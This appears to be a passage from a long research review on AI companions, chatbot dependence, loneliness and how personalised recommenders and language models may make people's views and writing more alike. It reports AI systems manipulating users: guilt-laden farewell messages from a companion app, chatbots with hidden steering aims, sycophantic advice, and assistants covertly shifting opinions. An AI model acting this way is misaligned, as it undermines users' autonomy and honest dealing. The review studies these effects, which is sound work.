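- **Pseudosocial companion (86 accounts):** people treat the chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist. Several mentioned its constant agreement and praise.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13 accounts):** people get caught up in the pursuit of knowledge, more than in stories or company.

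The largest group's chatbot use therefore resembles compulsive reading or gaming more than a love affair. This matters for treatment, because someone absorbed in a story may need a different outlet for it, while someone attached to a companion may need other company. Shen and colleagues suggest that substitute activities may work better for the roleplayers.

Of the 334 accounts, 197 described symptoms. The chatbot dominated the person's thoughts in 55% of those 197 and interfered with things like schoolwork in 32%. In 23% the person had tried and failed to cut down, and in 19% they felt bad when they couldn't use the chatbot. Two people dreamed they had relapsed. These reports match two of the three signs clinicians look for, withdrawal and negative consequences. The third, tolerance, is not among the nine symptoms the researchers list.

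Some people reported deleting an app and then reinstalling it, which looks more like wanting than absent-minded habit. Apps can also be designed to make leaving unpleasant. In 2025, Character.AI warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose, among other things, "the love that we shared".

Accounts like these show that some people suffer, and what it feels like, but not how common it is. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem, so the sample excludes people who chat happily or who quit without trouble. The posts also can't show that the chatbot caused the distress. A student might retreat into roleplay because they are failing at school, or fail because of the roleplay, and a post written months later may not make clear which happened. As with Instagram, people may also call a habit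 an addiction because they have heard others do so.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 adults who had used a chatbot called Day for a month, then told them the hidden aims the researchers had given Day for each conversation. Some participants had felt "pushed" when Day kept asking about their feelings. Learning the aims made some feel more in control but spoiled the experience for others. The study was about who steers a conversation, not addiction, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show how the month with Day affected anyone. But the interviews suggest that people can notice pressure from a chatbot and keep talking to it.

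### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people seek companions?

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have human friends too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

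Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries with a similar result. Most of those with a companion said they could open up to it more easily than to some friends or family members.

The share of people who use AI for companionship depends heavily on whether a survey asks about any use or daily use. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 72% had tried an AI companion, but only 13% used one daily. Among the adults in the British trial, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

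The Gallup survey's link between AI friends and loneliness does not show that AI friends make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to want one. This selection can even hide a benefit. Imagine 1,000 young people, 300 of them lonely. Half of the lonely people and a quarter of the other 700 get an AI companion. Suppose the companion then cures a fifth of its lonely users of their loneliness and harms nobody.

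| | People | Lonely at first | Lonely afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a companion | 325 | 150 (46%) | 120 (37%) |
| Without one | 675 | 150 (22%) | 150 (22%) |

A survey taken afterwards would show far more loneliness among the users, even though the companions had helped 30 people and hurt none. We could get the same result if companions made people lonely, so we can't tell from the survey which is happening.

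Experiments suggest that AI companions can relieve loneliness temporarily. De Freitas reports that talking to one helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week of daily use, the relief returned each time but did not build up. In another study De Freitas cites, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

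The different results may reflect different kinds of connection. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds were much more likely to say that the AI made them feel cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in general loneliness. A companion might provide emotional support in the moment without replacing human company. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it too can't show whether the bonds or the feelings came first.

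Random assignment solves the selection problem, but the trials so far have been shorter and less intensive than real use. Sahandi and Banks' participants spent about 47 minutes a day with their AI companions, and had on average created the companion they described 19 months earlier. In the trials, which lasted three or four weeks, participants were asked to spend five to ten minutes at a time with a chatbot they hadn't chosen. Longer use might produce stronger attachment, or people might get bored, as the falling ratings in the British trial suggest.

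Most of the outcomes also come from questionnaires. People who agree that they feel sad when a week of chats ends may feel mild regret or real distress, and a 6-point difference on a 100-point scale could come from many people feeling slightly sadder or a few feeling much worse. Records of whether people stay up late, cancel plans or fail to quit when they try would be better measures of dependence. The Replika trial came closest with its question about who had carried on, though this was also self-reported.

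### Ordinary assistants and companion apps

Most people who seek company from AI don't use a companion app. Of the British adults who had used AI for company or support, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used software made for companionship. Three-quarters of Sahandi and Banks' participants named a general-purpose assistant as their companion. In that survey, practical motives and companionship often went together. For example, someone may ask for help with a difficult email to their sister and then start talking about their relationship with her.

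Companion apps and general assistants probably carry different risks. People form more intense bonds with companion apps, and the evidence of manipulative farewells comes only from those apps because the audit did not test ordinary assistants. An assistant may affect each person less but reach many more people, including some who never went looking for a companion. The ChatGPT trial found very little emotional dependence on average, with a score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. A small number of users could still have serious problems despite that low average, and a small share of a very large user base can be many people.

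The British trials suggest that companies could, as a precaution, make new assistants less chummy without making them less useful. People rated the cold versions as helpful as the warm ones and found them more engaging as the month went on. Changing an assistant that people already know is riskier. De Freitas describes how Replika users mourned after the company removed erotic roleplay, and how some ChatGPT users reacted in a similar but milder way when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. In both cases, the people who had described the chatbot as a partner were the most likely to write about poor mental health and to want the old version back.

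## How could influence tailored to each person make people more alike?

A system can make people more alike by tailoring its influence to each person while steering them all towards the same preferences. Adapting to each user's existing interests should not have this effect by itself, since a chess player who gets chess videos and a gardener who gets videos about roses have no reason to become more like each other.

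A travel company that wants to fill one cruise ship might use an assistant that knows its customers well. The assistant tells a history teacher about the ruins near the second port and a tired parent about the children's club. They read different messages but end up on the same ship, because the company has personalised only the way it persuades them. A library does the opposite if it sends everyone the same form letter but recommends a different book in each. So we can't tell whether a product will make its users more alike just from knowing that it is personalised.

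### A simple model

A small model can separate the two kinds of tailoring. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each person has a position x on a scale, say from 0 (watches only quiet dramas) to 100 (watches only action films). The system has a common point m, and in each round it offers the person a mixture of m and their own position:

offer = (1 − p)·m + p·x

The person then moves a fraction a of the way from x to the offer. Their distance from m is therefore multiplied in each round by

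1 − a(1 − p)

Suppose m = 50, a = 0.1 and a person starts at 80. If p = 0, the system offers 50 and the person moves to 77. If p = 0.9, the system offers 77, which looks well fitted to this person, and they move only to 79.7. If p = 1.5, the system exaggerates the person's lean by offering 95, and they move to 81.5. For a given a and p, everyone's distance from 50 is multiplied by the same factor, so the spread of the whole population is too.

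| p | What the system offers | Spread left after 10 rounds | Spread left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same thing to everyone | 35% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | Something halfway between m and the person's taste | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | Something close to the person's taste | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | Exactly the person's taste | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | An exaggerated version of the person's taste | 163% | More than any real scale would allow |

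Personalising the destination raises p. When p is 0.9, people still converge, but slowly and in steps too small to notice. Personalising the method raises a, because people move further when a message suits them. If better messages double a to 0.2 while p stays at 0, 11% of the spread is left after ten rounds instead of 35%. Tailored persuasion can therefore make people alike faster than a broadcast would. When p is above 1, tailored persuasion drives people apart faster.

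A system can have a p below 1 simply because it has too little data. When it has only a few noisy clicks from a new user, its best estimate of that user's tastes lies between what those clicks suggest and what most people like. If the noise in the clicks is as large as the variation in people's tastes, the best estimate is halfway between the two, so p is 0.5.

The model leaves out friends, new experiences and people who react against what a system shows them, among other things. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) proves that people who repeatedly average their opinions with their contacts' can never polarise, even if they mix almost entirely with people like themselves. They can polarise if they also accept evidence more readily when it supports their own side, which has much the same effect as a p above 1. Friends can also counteract a platform. In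 the model in *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), people with many ties to those who disagree with them tend toward consensus when the platform's influence is weak, and toward lasting disagreement when it is strong.

### Where the common point comes from

One possible source of m is a shared model. Kirk and colleagues' 2024 paper on personalised alignment describes how developers usually steer a language model toward desired behaviour once for everybody, so all users start with the same defaults. When researchers asked an earlier system, WebGPT, what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and especially American customs. A couple who want a different kind of wedding can say so, but anyone who asks a vague question gets the default. A shared default gives everyone the same m and keeps p near 0 for users who haven't told the system what they want. Memory raises p only on subjects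 the user has already discussed.

Training on the averaged preferences of many raters sets that default. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that such training serves an "average user" who may not exist. In one example from the paper, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model that is always direct pleases 60% of them, while one that randomly gave direct answers 60% of the time and caveats 40% of the time would please only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for the highest average approval therefore favours direct answers every time, even though 40% of raters prefer caveats.

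On other questions, the average may suit nobody. If half of the raters want one paragraph and half want five, an answer of three paragraphs may annoy them all. The raters may also be a small group. Kirk and colleagues wrote that developers had typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people.

Gârbacea proposes letting models learn each person's preferences within limits. Style, tone and length could vary freely, value-laden subjects would need safeguards, and facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. Keeping facts the same is sensible because people ought to agree on them. But a cautious company might personalise only the style and keep the shared defaults on value-laden subjects. That would raise *a* without raising *p*, and the company's users could converge faster than they would with an impersonal model.

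Gârbacea also argues that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is itself manipulation, in response to the objection that detailed knowledge of users makes manipulation easier. This uses the word too broadly, because averaging preferences doesn't exploit anyone's weaknesses, although it could reduce variety just as much.

An operator with a single goal chooses m on purpose. The goal could be to spread a political opinion, sell the operator's own brand of coffee or get people to walk more. Personal data then helps mainly with the method, by raising a. *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2021) models a platform that hides some opposing views from its users and favours one of two opinions. If the platform favours that opinion strongly enough, this bias can determine what the population ends up believing.

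But favouring an opinion doesn't always produce agreement. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarises simulations by Peralta's group in which promoting a minority's opinion led to polarisation, while making it harder to see led to consensus. These results depend on one platform filtering what everyone sees. If several operators had different goals, m would vary between their products, and people might come to differ according to which product they used.

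### Learning from what is already popular

A system that recommends whatever has sold well can also lead people to the same products without anyone choosing that outcome. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) showed why online shops could steer buyers toward hits, although many people in the 2000s had hoped they would lead buyers to obscure products.

Their simplest model has two products, white and black. Without advice, each buyer picks white 70% of the time. The shop recommends whichever has sold more so far, and buyers follow the recommendation half the time. If white takes the lead, its share settles at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 85%. If black sells well early on and takes the lead, white's share settles at 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%, leaving black with 65% of the market even though buyers prefer white. White ends up in the lead about 73% of the time. In this model, early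 luck helps to decide where m lies, and later sales tend to reinforce it.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 buyers and 50 products on a map, where buyers preferred nearby products. A recommendation told a buyer about a product and temporarily made it more appealing. The standard recommender suggested the product that had sold best among similar buyers, while a modified version gave less weight to products that were popular with everyone. The researchers measured the concentration of sales with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few products account for nearly all sales.

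| | No recommender | Standard recommender | Popular items marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of sales (Gini) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each buyer knew about | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each buyer bought | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the modified recommender, each person bought a wider range of products, but people often discovered the same new ones. Total sales became slightly more concentrated, and buyers' purchases became more similar.

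*Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (Slee, 2009) shows this with a smaller simulation. When 48 customers all got recommendations from one pool, they tried an average of 3.5 products each, and the Gini coefficient was 0.79. When each got recommendations from only one other customer, they tried an average of 2.4 products, and the Gini coefficient was 0.52. Slee compares the first group to people on the same tall hill, who each see further but together see less of the ground. He chose these two runs to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often this effect occurs.

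Fleder and Hosanagar's result assumes that the recommender relies only on past sales, so it can never suggest a good product that nobody has bought yet. A recommender that always suggested the least popular product lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.45. A list of the five best-sellers raised it to 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either recommender would make its sales less concentrated.

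*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) examines what happens when engineers keep retraining a recommender on behaviour it has already influenced. The study simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and compared several recommenders with an ideal one that knew what each user would enjoy. This benchmark is fair because people with similar tastes would choose many of the same items even with perfect advice. The study measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had used by the number at least one of them had used.

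When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users briefly became a little more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations. With repeated retraining, this excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed the items. Users paired at random also became too similar. This effect was strongest when the system recommended whatever was popular overall, and weakest when it matched item features to each user's profile. The users who got the least enjoyment tended to be the ones whose choices had moved closest to those of the user most similar to them.

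Chaney and colleagues' result depends on the system treating a click on its own recommendation as a free choice. Someone who clicks on a hit because it was at the top of the page looks like a fan of hits. The system therefore places them closer to m than they really are, which has the same effect as lowering p. Engineers can partly correct for this by weighting the data differently, which in a preliminary test reduced the excess similarity and increased users' enjoyment. In Chaney and colleagues' work, as in Fleder and Hosanagar's, tastes never change, so only choices can converge.

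### A predictable user need not be a typical one

As described earlier, Russell argues that a system can get more clicks by making people more predictable. This would not necessarily make them more alike, because a person's choices can be regular without resembling other people's.

Suppose a second viewer has the same tastes as the one described earlier, who wants sport on half of all evenings and cooking on the rest. The system then changes their habits, so that one comes to watch sport on nine evenings in ten and the other comes to watch cooking on nine evenings in ten. Both are now easier to predict, but the difference between them, by the measure D used earlier, has risen from 0 to 0.8.

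Whether steering people toward predictable behaviour makes them more alike depends on where their behaviour is most regular. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the far-sighted recommender drew users toward one small region of tastes where their choices were more regular. If there had been several such regions, it might have been easier to lead each user to the nearest one rather than all of them to the same one. In practice, systems may still draw people toward shared tastes because they have more data about those tastes and can predict them better, but this is a conjecture.

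### People can change while the population stays the same

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) showed in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* that a recommender can change nearly everyone's opinion without changing the overall distribution of opinions. This can't happen in the simple model, where everyone who moves also moves closer to everyone else or further away.

In one model, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the latest recommendation. The system starts with a random recommendation and occasionally tries another, keeping whichever has earned the best response. If the system never tries another and people's original opinions have no lasting influence on them, everyone ends up holding whatever opinion the system first happened to show them.

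Suppose four people start at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some scale, and the system shows them 3, 1, 4 and 2. Surveys before and after would both find one person at each position, although all four have changed their minds. In a large population, people would end up, on average, as far from their own earlier opinions as from those of a randomly chosen stranger.

This exact result requires the recommendations to have the same spread as the original opinions. It also requires the system to experiment little and people to have no lasting attachment to their starting points. If the original opinion instead makes up a third of the final one, and the recommendation two-thirds, the formula in the paper implies that the population's spread falls by about a quarter:

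√((1/3)² + (2/3)²) ≈ 0.75

The spread of opinions falls because people with extreme opinions seldom receive an equally extreme recommendation on the same side. So even random recommendations, which don't steer everyone toward the same opinion, can make people somewhat more alike. Lanzetti and colleagues' main point is that a series of opinion polls showing no change is poor evidence that a recommender has had no influence, and that researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out.

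### The lock-in hypothesis

Language models can also make people more alike through their training data. People write essays, emails and posts with a model's help, developers train the next model partly on such text, and the new model then helps people write. This ties m to what people already say. In the simple model, if each new m is the average of everyone's current position, m stays where it was while people gather around it. The loop does not correct the average if it was wrong to begin with.

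Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop could leave a whole population confident of something false. They define lock-in as one set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines their own noisy measurements with what the AI reports. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result back to them.

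People mistake the AI's report for independent evidence, though it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own beliefs twice. The AI learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Lock-in to a false belief is certain if

(number of people) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

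The left-hand side is how much confidence the group gets back for each unit it puts in. If it is above 1, this confidence multiplies while new measurements only add up, so people become certain before the evidence can correct them. If it is 1 or below, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, it exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition.

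The condition may be much harder to meet in a large population because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' views, so that λ₁ is 1 divided by the number of people, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The result also depends on the double counting, and it leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

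According to Qiu and colleagues, personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, which doesn't remove the problem. In their formula, a loop between one person and one AI locks in when λ₁ × λ₂ is above 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other more than itself. People in separate loops could lock in to different beliefs, in which case their opinions would stop changing without converging.

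Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit forum where users debate contested views. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another language model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' views converged near one extreme. On one topic, they started out divided, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and finished at about 0.9. Plain averaging would have left them in the middle, so the drift must come from how these language models summarise and update opinions. People may not do the same, especially since the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority.

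The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on subjects such as morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The trend turned downward at all three replacements for which they had data. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

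This is weak evidence for lock-in. It rests on only three dates, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as what the new version was good at. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs, since someone might have found two or three tasks that the new version does well. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage and recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users.

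## Do people who write, decide or shop with AI become more alike?

In several experiments, people have written with an AI, consulted one or let one choose for them, and some of these experiments measured how similar the results were. People's writing and choices can become more alike without their preferences converging.

It also matters what people converge on. Ten friends who use a calculator to split a restaurant bill will all get the same total, and nobody loses anything. But if ten best men ask a chatbot for a wedding toast and get the same joke, it may be no better than what they would have written themselves.

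### How alike are the models' answers?

People who use different assistants might not converge if the assistants gave very different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how much models' answers differ on open-ended requests, which have many good answers. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and sent each one to more than 70 models, 50 times per model. For example, one user wanted a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and another wanted a description of some iPhone cases.

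To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For answers to unrelated requests, it was 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

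Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They looked instead at pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and one that compared it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, at least 61% of all pairs did. So much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same question, but not all of it. (The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the unrelated answers only as a reference for the scale.)

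Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

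We can't tell from these figures whether models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, and a thousand people might use it as often as the models do. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Whether models are growing more alike depends on what one measures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (a different Qiu from the one behind the lock-in hypothesis), compared 18 models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures. For each measure, they calculated

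score = (R − B) / (R − W)

where W is the average difference between two answers from the same model to the same request, B is the difference between answers from two different models, and R is the difference between answers picked at random from all the requests and models. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. For overall meaning, measured with embeddings, the score was (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91. It was only 0.34 for shared wording and 0.12 for how the answers opened.

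Over the three years, each model's answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21, although their overall meaning became more similar. Someone who switches assistants will therefore often get a similar idea in different words, while people who all stay with the same assistant may get increasingly similar answers.

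### Where the sameness comes from

The previous section suggested that a model's defaults come from training on many raters' averaged preferences, but this may be only part of the explanation. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness begins earlier, when a model learns to imitate human writing. They used about 1,000 examples to teach a model that had only learned to continue text to answer requests. None of the examples contained a metaphor about the topics they later tested, but the model already favoured one comparison for four of the five topics.

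The researchers then added one example per topic. When the example used the model's existing favourite, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92% of later answers, depending on the topic. When the example compared time to a sandwich, it had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The model picked up odd comparisons only after five to seven repetitions. This suggests that later training mostly strengthens favourites a model already has. But the favourites were not simply the most frequent comparisons in the training text, and the researchers do not yet know what determines them.

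Later training can also favour one good answer over others. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared their ratings with those of reward models, the software that scores answers during training. The scores matched human ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. A model trained on such scores may learn to prefer one of several equally good answers, so agreement between models on an open question is weak evidence that their answer is the best one.

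### Writing with suggestions

Similar AI suggestions won't necessarily produce similar writing, because writers can edit or ignore them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants wrote about cultural practices and values. A randomly chosen group got suggestions from an AI as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The Indian participants also had to work harder than the Americans to get a similar benefit from the suggestions.

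Here, what people wrote converged towards one group's conventions rather than towards better writing. This doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because someone who describes a family festival in an American style may celebrate it exactly as before.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Those people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, as judged by 500 other people, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

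*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Most participants didn't notice the suggestions' influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about the bias before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped".

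Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers explain that people who accept a suggestion end up writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant still deliberate, but evaluate and expand on the ideas it offers instead of searching their memory for ideas.

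These results show that an assistant can shift people's opinions, at least for the duration of a survey, but not that people became more alike. Suppose three people rate their support for the death penalty at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and an assistant argues in favour. If each rating rises by 5 points, the three people remain as far apart as before. If each rating moves a tenth of the way to 100, the ratings become 28, 55 and 82, and the gap between the lowest and highest shrinks from 60 to 54. Digital Watch reports that participants of all political leanings shifted, which could happen in either case.

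The bias in these experiments was also artificial. Ordinary assistants would have the same effect on a population only if most of them leaned the same way on the same issue, or if one of them dominated the market.

### Creative work with a personalised assistant

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported that generative AI made individuals more creative but reduced the variety of what they produced as a group. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) tested whether a personalised assistant would do better. In the experiment, 331 people each worked with a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sold laboratory-grown meat. The fully personalised assistant had a profile of the user's psychological traits and creative ability, and a summary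 of an interview about their marketing experience and how they liked to work.

People with the fully personalised assistant wrote better campaigns, according to an AI judge whose scores agreed fairly well with those of 200 human experts. The researchers also scored how much each campaign differed from the average one.

| Who wrote the campaign | Distance from the average campaign |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 |
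| Person with a generic assistant | 53.7 |
| Person with a partly personalised assistant | 56.5 |
| Person with a fully personalised assistant | 52.3 |

The campaigns the AI wrote alone were all good, scoring 8 out of 10, but they were much more alike than the ones people had worked on. On average, personalisation made no clear difference to how unusual a campaign was.

Kelley and colleagues nevertheless suggest that personalisation can counteract sameness. Among the best third of campaigns, those written with a fully personalised assistant were 20.5 points more unusual than those written with a generic one. This is weaker evidence than the overall comparison because the assistant affected which campaigns reached the top third, so the people in that third may have differed between the groups. The overall averages were also about the same, so the remaining campaigns written with a personalised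 assistant were presumably more alike than those written with the generic one.

Every participant used an AI, so the experiment can't show whether any of the assistants made people's work more alike than it would have been without AI. But it suggests that much of the variety came from the people. A company that replaces people with the AI might get equally good campaigns that are harder to tell apart.

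### Asking for advice

The best evidence on decisions comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose survey of sycophancy in 102 models appeared earlier. In their main experiment, in March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a list of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, how to estimate someone's tax bill, and how to rate a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. The researchers took the list from an earlier study, so they could not pick decisions that suited their argument.

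Participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or only a little. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. The extra instructions raised this to 77%.

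If people took this support at face value, those leaning towards more would choose even more, and those leaning towards less would choose even less. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart.

| | People leaning towards more | People leaning towards less | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 (not significant) |

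The ordinary chatbot therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, but the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The only decision where it widened by an at least marginally significant amount was how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The result was about the same for moral and non-moral decisions, and for simple and complex ones.

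Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push the two groups further apart. The survey had first asked them whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them think of divergence. Their predictions also concerned a slightly different measure, which replaced three yes-or-no choices with how sure people were. On that measure the groups still came closer, but by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22.

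### Does information explain the result?

Conlon and Schwardmann think people changed their views because the chatbot told them something useful. Several findings fit this explanation. After people talked to the ordinary chatbot, their errors on questions with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The two sides came closer together when the chatbot raised more arguments against the user's leaning, stated more facts, or mentioned a number close to the correct one.

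There was less support for other explanations. If people converged simply because the chat gave them time to reconsider, longer chats should have brought them closer together, but they did not. Neither did chats in which the AI asked more questions. Flattery didn't make people more receptive to opposing arguments. Confusion could also look like convergence by pushing people towards the middle of a scale, but it would have made their answers less accurate.

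Most of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not randomly vary how many facts the chatbot gave, and people who were already willing to change their minds may have prompted it to give more. The comparison between the two chatbots was randomised, and the more sycophantic one gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers. But its instructions also changed its tone, so we can't attribute the whole difference to information.

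Users may also have corrected for the chatbot's flattery. Suppose someone's tax bill is $9,000, and a chatbot shifts its estimate by $500 towards whatever the user seems to expect. A user who expects a high bill gets an estimate of $9,500, and one who expects a low bill gets $8,500. If both correct for this bias, they arrive at $9,000. Now suppose the chatbot shifts its estimate by $1,500 and they still correct for only $500. They arrive at $10,000 and $8,000, so they no longer agree. This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot produced so little convergence, and why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, since they should know better how much to correct.

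Only seven of the 30 decisions had a correct answer, and on those people moved towards better answers, as they should with good advice. It is harder to say whether convergence improved the other 23. People felt more confident that they had made the right decision for themselves, but hearing what most people do could also make them feel confident. The two groups' guesses about other participants' choices also moved closer together, so people may have learned something from the chatbot about what is normal. A generous person and a thrifty one arguably should give different amounts to a stranger, and advice that leads them to give similar amounts may leave one of them worse off.

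The experiment measured the gap between the averages of two groups, so people within each group could have become more varied even as the averages moved closer. The experiment also recorded choices made minutes after a chat, so it can't show whether anyone became more generous or more cautious in the long run. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have a stronger effect on questions tied to people's identity, such as politics.

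### Letting an agent choose

People can ignore an AI's advice, but an AI agent can make the choice for them. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' choices with people's own in two studies. The first used the profiles of 1,000 American Facebook users, collected between 2007 and 2012. For each user, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages the user already followed, such as Beyoncé's page and one about grilling outdoors. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised one received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a short description an AI had written from their posts. The researchers compared the agents' picks with a random selection from the same pairs.

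In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a list of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. Agents then picked the same number from the same lists. This time, the personalised agent relied on a 20-line summary of the person's past messages to ChatGPT.

The researchers measured distinctiveness by how unpopular the chosen items were with the public. They measured breadth by how evenly the choices were spread across categories such as sport and music, and by how much the items varied in their followers' personalities (for Facebook pages) or their content (for films, books and podcasts). The table shows how the agents' picks differed from the human choices, in standard deviations.

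| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
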